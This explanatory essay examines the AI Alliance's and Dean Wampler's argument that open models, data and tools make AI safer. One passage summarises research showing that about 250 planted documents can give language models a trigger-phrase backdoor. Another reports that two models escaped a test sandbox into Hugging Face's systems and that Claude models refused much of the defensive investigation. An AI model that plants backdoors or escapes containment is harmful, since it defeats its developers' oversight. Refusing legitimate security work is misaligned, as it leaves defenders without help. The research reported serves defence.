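# Dean Wampler and the AI Alliance on whether open AI can be safe

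## Who are Dean Wampler and the AI Alliance, and what do they mean by "open"?

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities, research institutes and nonprofits that promotes open artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta, which owns Facebook, launched it in December 2023. The Alliance's head of technology is Dean Wampler, a software engineer at IBM. Wampler and the Alliance both argue that AI is safer when its models, data and tools are open, because more people can inspect, test and improve them. Critics of open release reply that a developer cannot take back a dangerous model once others have copied it. The disagreement depends largely on what "open" means, since the word can refer to a single downloadable file or to everything that went into making a model.

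The models behind chatbots consist mostly of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, usually without the data or code its developer used to train it.

### Wampler's route to the Alliance

Wampler's background is in data engineering. After a doctorate in physics at the University of Washington, he spent years working on systems that process streams of data across many machines, and he wrote several programming books, including *Programming Scala*. According to *Dean Wampler*, his profile at the publisher O'Reilly, he led an engineering team at Lightbend that worked with open-source tools such as Apache Spark and Kafka. At Anyscale he worked on Ray, an open-source system for spreading machine learning over many computers. He then worked at Domino Data Lab and later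 at IBM Research, where he led engineering for a platform called Accelerated Discovery.

This history shows in his argument, which starts from how programmers build, test and distribute ordinary software. Wampler (2024) gave the talk *AI in the Open* at AI Camp in Chicago in February 2024. He asked early on whether AI is like other software, and most of what he says about openness follows from his answer.

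Wampler's earlier title at the Alliance was IBM's principal technical representative. He also led its trust and safety working group with Joe Spisak of Meta, and the AI Alliance's *Trust & Safety Working Group* page still listed them both in December 2025. Spisak had run the open-source program for Llama, Meta's earlier family of models, and has since moved to the startup Reflection AI, where he heads open source, according to SXSW London's *Joe Spisak*. By November 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page listed Wampler as head of technology, in charge of the technical direction of its working groups and open-source projects. MLconf, a machine-learning conference, introduces him as IBM Research's head of technology for the Alliance, so he argues for openness as an employee of one of its two founders.

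### The coalition and what its founders gain

More than 50 organizations joined the AI Alliance at the start. They included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the physics laboratory CERN, NASA, the US National Science Foundation, many universities, and Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website for sharing models. The members planned benchmarks for responsible AI, a catalog of vetted safety tools, open models in many languages, and teaching material for the public and policymakers. They did not promise to open their own models. In the launch announcement, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that shared tools could help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not".

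Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*, noted the absence of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the best-known closed models. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, interpreted the coalition as an attempt to challenge OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. IBM's research chief, Darío Gil, complained to Weiss that the year's talk about AI had centered on a "very small number of institutions". He answered "You know who" when asked which institutions he meant.

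The AI Alliance announced its first two working groups, on safety tools and policy advocacy, and it still does both kinds of work. By June 2025 it had more than 180 members and had split into two nonprofits. One, which the AI Alliance (2025) described as a lab for research and education, is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Organizations join this "Community" for free and contribute staff time or other resources. The other, the Association, is a trade body under section 501(c)(6), and companies pay to belong. One AI Alliance price list runs from $1,250 a year for a small firm to $75,000 for an "anchor member". Anthony Annunziata, an IBM executive, became founding co-chair of both bodies, alongside a representative of Meta.

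The Association's dues pay for policy work, including lobbying. It plans to brief Congress, the administration and federal agencies, and it supports Project Tapestry, the Alliance's effort to build an open model jointly. "The other side is well-organized and well-funded," the AI Alliance tells prospective members, warning that regulation could block open models. Membership now exceeds 200 organizations. The Alliance publishes safety tools, while its sister body campaigns against restrictions on some of its members' products, which is a reason to look at what those members earn from openness.

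IBM has a fairly clear business interest in open models, because it sells software and services that other companies use to run AI and does not need to own the best model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Arvind Krishna AMA at IBM Think 2026* (2026), IBM's chief executive thinks that models keep overtaking one another and must become interchangeable, while value moves to the platform that connects and governs them. A company that sells the platform gains when models are cheap and easy to swap, and open models help make them so. The AI Conference's *Anthony Annunziata* credits the Alliance's co-founder with basing IBM's product strategy on open technologies.

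Meta's interest has changed since the launch. In 2023 it made its money from advertising and did not sell access to its models, so it gave up little by releasing Llama's weights, and it gained outside developers who built on its work. The AI Alliance counts more than a billion downloads of Llama and tens of thousands of variants on Hugging Face alone. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a public letter in July 2024 that Meta also did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform.

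Meta now has its own model business to protect. It sells developers access through an online service, and in October 2026 it kept its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, closed. But it also released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters (roughly, weights), in August 2026, and those of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion, on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) offers the weights under the company's own license and doesn't mention training data.

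Lambert (2026) summarizes that license's many conditions in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse". A company that makes more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta before it deploys the model in products. Every user must accept an acceptable use policy. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so developers cannot be sure they are allowed to train other models on them. The license does allow internal research and internal applications, and Lambert expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

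Meta is probably still a member of the Alliance, but it no longer has a visible part in running it. The Association's website still listed Meta as a member in July 2026. But the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page of August 2026 shows nobody from Meta on either board, a year after the company co-chaired both, and the same is true of the November version. Yann LeCun, who left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs, sits on the Community's board and is the Alliance's chief science advisor.

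### What a developer can release

A developer can publish the parts of a model separately. These include the weights and the inference code, which defines the model's architecture and uses the weights to produce answers. Documentation, often a "model card", describes the model and its test results. Developers can also publish the training code, which produced the weights, and the training data. Some go further and publish checkpoints (copies of the weights from partway through training), the code that prepared the data, or the code for their evaluations.

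To explain why it matters which parts come out, Wampler sets two production lines next to each other. One is for an ordinary program in the language Python:

1. Programmers write source code, which people can read, along with further code that runs the building and testing.
2. They build the program and put it through all their quality checks.
3. They package it and place it in a secure, trusted repository. The project's owner controls this process.
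4. Users install the package from there.

"Open source", for such a program, means that anyone can read the code at the start of the line. The line for a model looks similar but differs at nearly every step:

1. Developers write less source code than before, mainly to tell a software library such as PyTorch how to train the model. They add an enormous set of training data, which they have filtered and formatted.
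2. Training takes the place of the build. Developers may test some code here, but the essential testing comes later.
3. The finished model goes into a repository.
4. Developers tune the model for "alignment", by which the talk means output that fits the user's goals and contains nothing objectionable. They may do some modest fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Or they may undertake a large program of training on human feedback and of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
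5. The tuned model goes into a repository again, possibly a different one, and users fetch it from there to run it.

Wampler calls the finished model that users receive a "black box". Its file contains billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them what the model will do. The readable parts come from the early stages of development, and developers rarely publish them. Users therefore have to rely on the builder's reputation and test the model aggressively themselves, before and after tuning. This testing is harder than what programmers are used to, because a model's outputs are probabilistic and the same question can get different answers.

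The comparison between weights and a compiled program works better for inspection than for alteration. A programmer who has only the compiled version of a program can change very little in it. Someone who has only a model's weights can change the model a great deal, because fine-tuning starts from the weights and needs neither the original data nor the original training code. Wampler counts cheap tuning among the benefits of open models. For adapting a model, weights are more like source code, so people who care mostly about adaptation can reasonably call them open, though people who care about understanding models can just as reasonably object.

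### Three definitions

Wampler observes in the talk that when many people call a model "open", they usually mean it has "no usage restrictions", meaning that the weights are available and anyone may do what they like with them. Wampler reports this usage without endorsing it.

In 2025 the Alliance published its own working definition, under which a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) is open source if someone with technical training can reasonably run, examine, change and share it. The Alliance typically expects such a model to come with its weights, inference code, a permissive license and a model card. A model can count as open source without its training data and training code, which the Alliance classes separately as "open science". The Alliance encourages developers to release both, and runs an Open Trusted Data Initiative to supply well-documented data.

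The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for more. Its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024 requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers do not have to release data they have no right to share.

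| | Common usage, as Wampler describes it | AI Alliance, 2025 | Open Source Initiative, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes | yes | yes |
| Inference code | not specified | yes | yes |
| License | no restrictions on use | "permissive" | use for any purpose |
| Training code | rarely released | encouraged | required |
| Training data | rarely released | encouraged | detailed information required |

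The Alliance uses the word "permissive" more loosely than one might expect. Its list of qualifying models begins with Llama, whose license forbids certain uses and requires the very largest companies to ask Meta for permission. Llama therefore fails the test of "no usage restrictions", and it fails the Open Source Initiative's test as well. The list also includes OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and training code. Because the label covers both models, users can learn little from it about what a release includes.

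The Alliance deliberately keeps its definition loose. At the launch, IBM's Sriram Raghavan told Lazzaro that "open" has different gradations and that the members might work out a framework for classifying them. The 2025 statement argues that if only a complete release counts as open, a company that cannot or will not publish its data has less reason to publish its weights. The Alliance also fears that if regulators write a narrow definition into law, a few large companies could end up as the only owners of the leading technology. It points out that the definition of open-source software was settled only after years of practice.

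Critics say this looseness lets companies claim openness without doing much to earn it. Lazzaro quotes researchers who in 2023 called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest", and adds that Meta seemed to be changing the ideals of open source instead of embracing them. Companies also have a legal reason to want the label, because the European Union's AI Act exempts providers of some open-source models from part of its documentation duties. Lambert makes a similar complaint about the newer Muse Spark Open. He welcomes it as a boost for American open models, but says its acceptable-use policy alone makes it "extremely not open-source" by the standards of the software world.

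The argument from incentives has some force, but it does not require calling a model "open source". Calling it "open-weight" already gives the company credit for what it has released without claiming anything further, and Meta chose that term for Muse Spark Open. The press is less careful and still uses "open source", as in SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). The distinction also matters for Wampler's safety argument, part of which is that people can read code and data, and computers can scan them for vulnerabilities and bad content. But a model can meet the Alliance's baseline even if its training code and data are both unpublished.

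## How is openness supposed to make AI safer?

Wampler's argument rests mainly on inspection. AI systems give attackers new ways in, so he considers it critically important that people can look inside them. The argument appears in pieces across the slides of *AI in the Open* and of a talk he gave in New York in August 2024, at a summit on decentralized AI. Wampler (2024), in *Issues Blocking AI Adoption*, repeats the earlier comparison between software and models and adds a definition of what a well-behaved model is. Put together, the steps are:

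1. People can read source code and training data. Computers can therefore scan both for security vulnerabilities and bad content.
2. Nobody can read a model's weights this way.
3. If the developer withholds the code and data, users must rely on the developer's reputation and do a lot of "black-box" red teaming themselves. They give the model inputs and judge it only by its outputs.
4. That is a heavy burden for one user. People should pool their resources to test and align models, create standards, and train more people in AI and its safety.
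5. Developers should therefore make AI as open as possible, "but with appropriate safeguards".

Wampler treats scanning and shared testing as benefits of openness. Scanning requires published code and data, but shared testing requires only a model that many people can run, so a developer who publishes only weights allows shared testing but not scanning.

The condition in step 5 matters because critics of open release mostly doubt that adequate safeguards exist. Wampler doesn't say in either talk what those safeguards would be. He comes closest when he advises application developers to keep humans in the loop and to use conventional tools for facts, logic and planning. He adds that no successful product is just a chat window on top of a "bare" model. This advice is sensible, but it sets no condition for releasing the weights, and anyone who downloads a model can ignore it.

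The Alliance was more specific in 2024, when it commented on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. Wampler did not sign the comment. The Alliance proposed that developers of open models red-team and fine-tune them before release and supply safety tools to people who build on them. After release, the Alliance said, developers should collect reports of harmful outputs and run bug bounty programs, which reward people for reporting flaws.

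In the same comment, the Alliance argues that anyone can look for vulnerabilities in an open model that might stay hidden in a closed one. It adds that open models are easier to study, and that this research can reveal weaknesses all models share. This argument depends less on training data than Wampler's does, because researchers can experiment on a model's weights even though they cannot interpret them.

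### How far the comparison with software holds

Wampler's summary of *AI in the Open* recommends following the path of open-source software "while recognizing what is new". Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) are warier of the comparison. They say policymakers inherited from open-source software the idea that AI is either "open" or "closed", which they call a dangerous oversimplification. Public scrutiny works well for ordinary programs because people can read the code, predict what it should do, and repair it after release, but models differ in all three respects.

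Programmers can usually work out what a suspicious line of source code does. They can read a line of training data just as easily, but they learn little from it about how the finished model will behave. The trust and safety group that Wampler co-led acknowledges in the AI Alliance's *Introduction to Trust and Safety* that developers cannot train a model to avoid hate speech completely, even if they filter hateful content out of the data. Users therefore still have to test the model, even when a scan finds no problems in the dataset.

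Wampler has worked on testing more than on any other difficulty. Wampler (2024) told an audience in San Francisco that automated testing of probabilistic systems is "dang hard". Wampler (2025) explains why in *Generative AI*. If an ordinary program's output changes, programmers know that something has broken. A model's answers vary anyway, so it is hard to tell whether a new version has improved or lost an ability.

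He offers partial remedies and warns that the problem isn't solved:

- Developers can confine the model to a small part of the application and test everything else as usual.
- They can check its output with other tools, for example by running generated code through a compiler.
- They can write narrow benchmarks, each with many examples of one kind of request, though someone must still decide what score counts as a pass.
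- They can have a larger model judge the answers of a smaller one.

He also suggests, more radically, that developers stop verifying a model's behavior and instead tune the model until it passes the benchmark. That would make the benchmark even more important, since a model tuned to pass a narrow test may still fail in situations the test doesn't cover.

*How Will AI Change Software?* (Wampler, 2026) names testing as an underappreciated reason why companies' larger AI projects fail. In *How Can We Test Enterprise AI Applications?*, Wampler admits that he and most of his fellow enterprise developers don't know how to test applications built on generative AI. This is a problem for the claim that many testers make a model safe. But it strengthens his case for publishing data and code, because users who receive only weights have little besides testing to rely on.

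The comparison with open-source software is weakest when a flaw has to be fixed after release. The maintainers of an open-source program can't recall the flawed copies, but they can publish a corrected version, and most users want it and install it. To correct a model, a developer usually has to train it further and publish new weights, and anyone who prefers the old behavior can keep the old file. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open-weight models, adds that users can remove built-in safeguards by fine-tuning.

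The Alliance does not dispute that release is irreversible. NIST's draft recommended that developers be able to withdraw access to a model and monitor its use. The Alliance objected that this was "inconsistent with the very nature of open foundation models", which draw much of their value from the absence of central control. It asked instead for a commitment to fix problems as they arise, which protects people who install the next version.

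### What happened with LAION-5B

The best-known case of outsiders finding a serious fault in open training data involves LAION-5B, a dataset that the nonprofit LAION compiled for AI research. It contained about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, with their captions. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Hendrix, 2023).

In September 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began investigating LAION's public dataset after a tip. Another researcher had seen keywords in it that suggested it might contain child sexual abuse material, according to Fortune (2023). Thiel's team avoided viewing the images. Instead, they used software that computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each image and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation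 Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organizations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023.

The validated links made up roughly one in 5.8 million. No person could have searched the whole dataset for them, but a computer with the right list could, much as Wampler's first step assumes. Outsiders could not have run that check on a developer's private training data. LAION (2024) itself argues that an open dataset is the safest kind because anyone can see what is in it.

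The case also shows how much depends on someone checking the data. LAION had filtered for illegal material before publication, but the links got through. In early 2023 it computed hashes of its images to stop attackers from slipping false ones into the dataset. It didn't compare those hashes with the large lists held by child-protection organizations until after the Stanford report.

That comparison took most of the following spring. LAION obtained about 16 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and more from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 in the Stanford report, and thinks many of the others were already dead. On August 30, 2024, it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned dataset of about 5.5 billion link-caption pairs. It concluded that the best current filters are not reliable enough on their own and that developers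 should also use the expert organizations' lists.

LAION also created something close to a software patch. People who hold copies of the old dataset can compare them with the new one and delete any entries the new one lacks. Those entries include tens of millions of harmless ones, so the comparison doesn't reveal which links are illegal. LAION complained that it had learned of the problem from the press, one day before the report came out. Security researchers customarily warn a program's maintainers first and give them time to fix the flaw, and LAION wanted the same treatment.

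Removing links from the dataset didn't change models that developers had already trained on the images. Thiel praised the cleanup but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. One of them was an older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. It remained on Hugging Face until the day before LAION's announcement, more than eight months after the original report. The company Runway ML took it down days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why it was still there, but people who had already downloaded it could keep their copies.

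### Documents that no list contains

Thiel's method worked because child-protection organizations already knew the images. New text that an attacker writes to corrupt a model is much harder for a scanner to find.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied this threat in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a small number of documents in the training data, intended to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. In the main experiment, the hidden behavior was producing gibberish, which is harmless.

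Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to corrupt. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents were enough to corrupt models of every size they tested, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

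This is a problem for both checks Wampler describes. Someone scanning the data has to notice a few hundred unfamiliar documents in an enormous collection, and someone testing the model will see normal behavior unless they happen to use the right phrase.

Anthropic is more hopeful and thinks the situation somewhat favors defenders, because attackers must commit to their documents before defenders inspect the data and the trained model. If the developer withholds the data, outsiders lose part of that advantage because they can inspect only the model. The finding therefore lowers expectations of what scanning can achieve, but Wampler's reason for publishing the data still holds. Publishing it may also help attackers somewhat, since it shows them which sources a developer uses, and Anthropic considers getting text into the training data to be their main difficulty. It is hard to say whether publication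 helps defenders or attackers more.

The experiments also have limits. Thirteen billion parameters is far fewer than Muse Spark Open's 816 billion, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

### What developers would have to publish

Wampler's strongest reason for openness is thus a reason to publish training data and code, which the AI Alliance's working definition leaves optional. The Alliance says this data and code can be especially helpful to researchers working on safer AI. But a developer can meet the definition without publishing either, leaving users at Wampler's third step, where they rely on the developer's reputation and their own tests.

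James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist, writes in an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, "Open weights answer 'Can I run this?'" Only open source, in his view, lets people decide whether to trust a model, and nearly all American and Chinese labs go no further than open weights. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), from OLMo's developer Ai2, similarly credits open weights with letting people use and adapt a model, but Ai2 releases more than weights so that people can also understand how the model works.

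In August 2024, Wampler said that most users accepted "open" models whose training data had an unknown history, but that this would probably change. He suggested using distributed ledgers, shared records that no single party controls, to secure the data supply chain. When Meta released Muse Spark Open more than two years later, its announcement did not mention training data, so the change, if it is happening, is slow.

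The Alliance can still rely on its other argument, that researchers learn a lot by experimenting on weights alone. Work by Souly and colleagues partly supports this. They fine-tuned Llama's weights to study backdoors at the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. But they repeated some of those experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so open weights were useful for this research but not essential.

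In another set of experiments, they resumed a model's training from the halfway point, which required much more than the weights. They used Pythia, whose developers had published the complete training code, the intermediate checkpoints and the internal state of the training process. A release that met only the Alliance's baseline would not have let them do this.

An incident in July 2026 provides a more practical argument for open weights. Two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated testing environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but both refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails. Brookings concludes that such guardrails can stop defenders from finding and fixing security holes. Defenders can adjust an open-weight model to do this work, though attackers can adjust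 one too.

### What "safety" means in this argument

In August 2024 Wampler defined alignment as assuring that a model or application "works as intended". He listed six requirements: results must be accurate, secure and useful to the person who asked for them, and must avoid bias, objectionable content and copyrighted material. His account of safety hardly touches on models that escape from their sandboxes.

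Wampler called alignment the hardest obstacle to wider adoption of generative AI. He co-led the Alliance's trust and safety work because he believed businesses and consumers would not widely adopt AI they could not trust. Both are an engineer's concerns about whether a product is reliable enough to use.

The Alliance's trust and safety guide likewise deals mainly with "known harms", such as hate speech and leaks of proprietary data, but adds that most of its concepts can fit broader definitions. The AI Alliance's *Glossary of Terms* defines alignment as how well a system's outputs and behavior match the objectives of its users and providers. It also quotes the research group EleutherAI's wider definition, which refers to human values and goals.

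Wampler does not mention the risk that a model will pursue its own goals against its developers' wishes, which many AI safety researchers call "misalignment." "Works as intended" is broad enough to rule this out in principle, but none of his six requirements addresses it directly. Scanning the training data for vulnerabilities and bad content would probably not detect it. Researchers who can experiment on the weights have a better chance of detecting it, so the Alliance's argument about research access applies better to this risk than Wampler's argument about readable data.

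The omission may follow from how he expects people to use AI. In his January 2026 talk, he said AI works for personal productivity "with careful supervision by the user" but not for "grandiose" projects in autonomy. If a person checks each result, the main dangers are the ones on his list. Such supervision protects less once developers let models act on their own for long periods.

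## What have Wampler and the Alliance built, and what does it show?

In its 2024 survey, the trust and safety group that Wampler co-led asked the Alliance's members how they kept their AI applications safe. Spisak, Greco and nine others, including Wampler, reported on 110 responses. On average, respondents rated the importance of safety at about 8 out of 10. Two-thirds had not seen a use case too risky to deploy. They most wanted better safety evaluations, because they did not trust the existing benchmarks. Automated red teaming came next, followed by better guardrails, which are software that filters a model's inputs or outputs.

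These answers are decent evidence of what developers in the coalition wanted but weak evidence that the applications were safe, because the respondents were judging their own work. About half the responses came from enterprises, which made up only 19% of the membership. Members mainly used AI for chatbots, coding assistants and summaries, and OpenAI's closed GPT models were among their most popular choices, along with Llama, so the two-thirds figure isn't specific to open models. It also doesn't show whether releasing weights is safe, since a company can be right about its own chatbot without knowing what strangers would do with the same model.

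Spisak and colleagues also looked at what developers outside the survey were publishing, and wrote that companies had kept releasing open models but safety had been "less of a focus". Meta and IBM, which both release open models, led the group that wrote this, so the admission carries more weight than the respondents' high rating of safety.

### Tools for evaluating and filtering models

The Alliance has responded partly with teaching material. Its *AI Trust and Safety User Guide* introduces developers to other organizations' work, including NIST's framework for managing AI risks and the risk categories and benchmarks of MLCommons, an industry consortium. The guide also covers cybersecurity and gives some practical advice on building safe systems, which the Alliance is still asking volunteers to "greatly expand."

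The Alliance's evaluation projects deal more directly with the distrust of benchmarks. One is a course on how evaluation tools work, and another is a "reference stack", an example set of tools that developers can use together. Unitxt, an affiliated project, is a software library that splits an evaluation into reusable parts so one team can run another's tests. BenchBench measures how closely benchmarks agree about the same models, and the Alliance hosts a version for safety benchmarks. If two safety benchmarks rank the same models in very different orders, developers have good reason to ask what each one measures.

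The guardrail models come from individual members. Meta's Llama Guard checks both the user's message and the model's reply for several common kinds of harmful content. IBM's Granite Guardian does a similar job, using the categories in IBM's own catalog of AI risks. Developers can run these filters on their own machines and adapt them, but a filter protects only the application in which a developer installs it.

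In Spisak and colleagues' review, the clearest sign of adoption is for the LM Evaluation Harness, which runs many benchmarks in a common format. Hundreds of research papers and dozens of organizations, including Nvidia, have used it. The Alliance recommends this tool but did not create it. Spisak and colleagues also mention one measured safety gain. Researchers altered existing open models with a technique called precision knowledge editing and reported that the results were two to five times safer, with no loss of performance. The Alliance expects openness to lead to this sort of improvement, since outsiders need the weights to make it. However, Spisak and colleagues don't explain what "two to five times safer" means, and they give no comparable figures for the guardrails.

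### Wampler's testing project

Wampler's main contribution is a project on testing applications that contain a generative model. An ordinary software test gives code a fixed input and compares the output with the correct one. Many programmers write the test first, then write code to pass it.

A model's answers vary, and it can word a correct one in many ways, so a test that requires an exact match would reject good answers. Researchers who build models are used to this and report statistics instead, but a developer still has to decide whether to ship the product. *Testing Generative AI Agent Applications*, the AI Alliance guide that grew out of Wampler's project, gives the example of a model that scores 85% on a benchmark of high-school mathematics. Whether that is good enough depends on the application.

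Wampler's first piece of advice is to remove randomness wherever possible. In *Lessons Learned Writing Unit Tests for Chatbots*, Wampler (2026) illustrates this with a chatbot for a healthcare provider. Patients ask for the same few things in many different words. The model only sorts each message into a category, and ordinary code then sends a fixed reply. A patient who is gasping for breath after starting a new drug gets the message "Please hang up and dial 911…" instead of medical advice written by the model. Wampler suggests that a first version of the chatbot could only sort messages and pass each one to the right person or system.

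The sorting can still go wrong, so developers test it with the narrow benchmarks that Wampler recommends, which he calls "unit benchmarks". The AI Alliance's *Unit Benchmarks* describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers choose one behavior. The chatbot has three: recognizing an emergency, recognizing a request for a prescription refill, and recognizing any "other" message.
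2. They ask a language model to write test messages for that behavior, each with its correct label. The prompt for emergencies supplies examples, such as trouble breathing or a sharp pain in the chest, and asks for at least 100 more.
3. A stronger "teacher" model checks whether each message is relevant and its label correct.
4. The chatbot sorts the messages, and a program counts how many of its labels match.
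5. The developers compare the score with the one they require.

In one of the generated messages, a patient's heart has been racing since they started a prescription. The expected answer is the label "emergency", the body part "heart", and a placeholder for the drug's name. The chatbot returns labels instead of free text, so a program can check its answers exactly.

Wampler leaves the last step to the developers. His slide reads only "Decide what 'pass' means…". To give an invented example, a team might write 200 messages of each kind and require the chatbot to recognize 99% of emergencies, because a missed one could kill someone, and 95% of everything else.

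| Kind of message (invented figures) | Sorted correctly | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 197 of 200 (98.5%) | 99% | fail |
| Refill | 198 of 200 (99%) | 95% | pass |
| Other | 199 of 200 (99.5%) | 95% | pass |

The chatbot sorted 594 of 600 messages correctly, or 99%, but separate benchmarks show that half of its mistakes were missed emergencies. A team that looked only at the overall score might have released it.

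The Alliance calls its figure of 100 test messages arbitrary and expects the right number to range from tens to thousands, depending on the behavior. For emergencies, 100 is too few, because a chatbot that misses 1% of emergencies has about a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 independent test messages (0.99^100). With 500 messages, the chance falls below 1%. But more messages take more time and money, and 100 benchmarks of 100 messages each already require 10,000 calls to a model. The Alliance suggests running only the relevant benchmarks after a small change and the full set less often.

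That calculation also assumes that the test messages resemble what real patients write and that their labels are right. The Alliance found that its generated data sometimes labeled emergencies as refill requests and refill requests as emergencies, especially when a small model generated the data. If nobody catches an emergency labeled as a refill request, the chatbot is marked wrong for recognizing the emergency and right for missing it. The teacher model is supposed to catch these errors, but it is also a language model and can make its own. Wampler recommends adding real interactions to the synthetic ones. That seems essential for anything medical, although privacy law may forbid using patients' records this way.

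The method works best when a fixed reply will do. Wampler acknowledges that developers still have to design and test for the many other questions patients might ask, where the model has to write the answer itself. The guide is a self-described work in progress, with only placeholders for its sections on several advanced tools. It includes working code and a sample chatbot, but its introduction and chapter on unit benchmarks name no company that has adopted the method and report no measurements of errors before and after using it.

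The method does not depend on open models either. The AI Alliance's *Testing Strategies and Techniques* applies it equally to remote services such as ChatGPT. Open weights make it cheaper to use, though, because developers can run small models on their own computers without paying for each test. So the project supports Wampler's view that people should share testing methods, but it provides little evidence that anyone should publish a model's weights.

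### The Open Trusted Data Initiative

Wampler's case for openness relies on people being able to examine training data. The Open Trusted Data Initiative is the Alliance's attempt to make suitable data easier to find. Wampler (2025), in *Open Trusted Data Initiative (OTDI) Overview*, sets three tests for open data:

- An open-use license covers every item in the dataset.
- The dataset has clear provenance, meaning that its origin and history are known.
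- Someone has managed it carefully since its creation.

For the first test, Wampler asks in his slides whether a dataset's license is valid for everything inside it. An open license alone doesn't settle this, because a person can put one on a collection of web pages without having any right to license the pages.

The Alliance also keeps a catalog, which it builds from the descriptions that accompany datasets on Hugging Face. The AI Alliance's *The Dataset Catalog* (2025) explains how it filtered them, using a snapshot from October 24, 2025:

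1. Hugging Face hosted about 554,000 datasets.
2. About 493,000 had descriptions that the Alliance's software could read.
3. Only 123,000 of those specified a license.
4. About 109,000 had a license that the Alliance could identify.
5. About 95,000 had a permissive license or were in the public domain, and these make up the catalog.

Roughly one dataset in six passed. Much supposedly open data fails the most basic requirement: three-quarters of the datasets with readable descriptions had no stated license.

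But the filter applies only part of Wampler's first test, and it relies on the uploader to state the license correctly. The Alliance warns that it does not yet check whether the descriptions match the data. The AI Alliance's *Answering the Questions What Are Open and Trusted* announced plans for software to verify claims about license, provenance and management. Until that software is working, a dataset's place in the catalog shows only that someone attached an acceptable license to it. The filter would not have exposed the illegal links in LAION-5B, which investigators found by checking the images themselves.

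The AI Alliance's separate and much shorter *Open Trusted Data Catalog*, on Hugging Face, lists 38 items that the Alliance says meet its criteria. The Alliance describes the list as partial and unfinished, but the gap between 38 and 95,000 still gives some idea of how much checking remains.

The AI Alliance names IBM, Sony, Salesforce, Cornell University and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web, among the initiative's contributors. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, worked with the Alliance to add machine-readable versions of Wikipedia's English and French articles, according to the AI Alliance's *Open Trusted Wikimedia Datasets*. These contributions suggest that organizations will supply data, but they don't show that developers have trained models on it or that those models behave better. The catalog reports no evidence of either.

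### Project Tapestry

In April 2026 the Alliance launched Project Tapestry, its most ambitious effort, in which institutions around the world are to train a large model together. Yann LeCun, who became the Alliance's chief science advisor the same month, has been the project's most prominent advocate. He argues that AI is becoming infrastructure, that infrastructure tends to become open over time, and that open weights are not enough. "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process," he says on the Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page. The Alliance also quotes him calling the project "a test" of whether the most advanced AI can be built as open infrastructure.

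The project's main purpose is "sovereignty", by which the Alliance means that countries, companies and communities control the AI they use. Many of them have valuable data that they cannot or will not hand over. In a design document, the AI Alliance (2026) therefore describes a cycle in which the data stays put:

1. A coordinator sends every participant, or "node", the same base model.
2. Each node trains the whole model on its own data for hundreds or thousands of steps.
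3. Each node subtracts the old weights from its new ones and sends back the difference. This is its weight update.
4. The coordinator combines the updates into a new base model, and the cycle begins again.

In an invented example, a single weight starts at 0.50. Training raises it to 0.56 at one node and 0.52 at another, so the updates are +0.06 and +0.02. If the coordinator simply averages the updates, the new value is 0.54. A real model has billions of weights. Each node can also keep its own version of the model, adapted to its language or laws, and does most of the safety work on that version itself.

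Wampler co-leads the architecture work. About 30 researchers and partners met in Paris in May 2026 to plan the project, and the AI Alliance reports that he told them averaging would not be enough. He wanted reviewers with powers like those of an open-source project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. He also discussed keeping a version history of all contributions and being able to roll back a single update. The aim was to prevent "capture", in which one participant changes its strategy and takes away something the others depend on.

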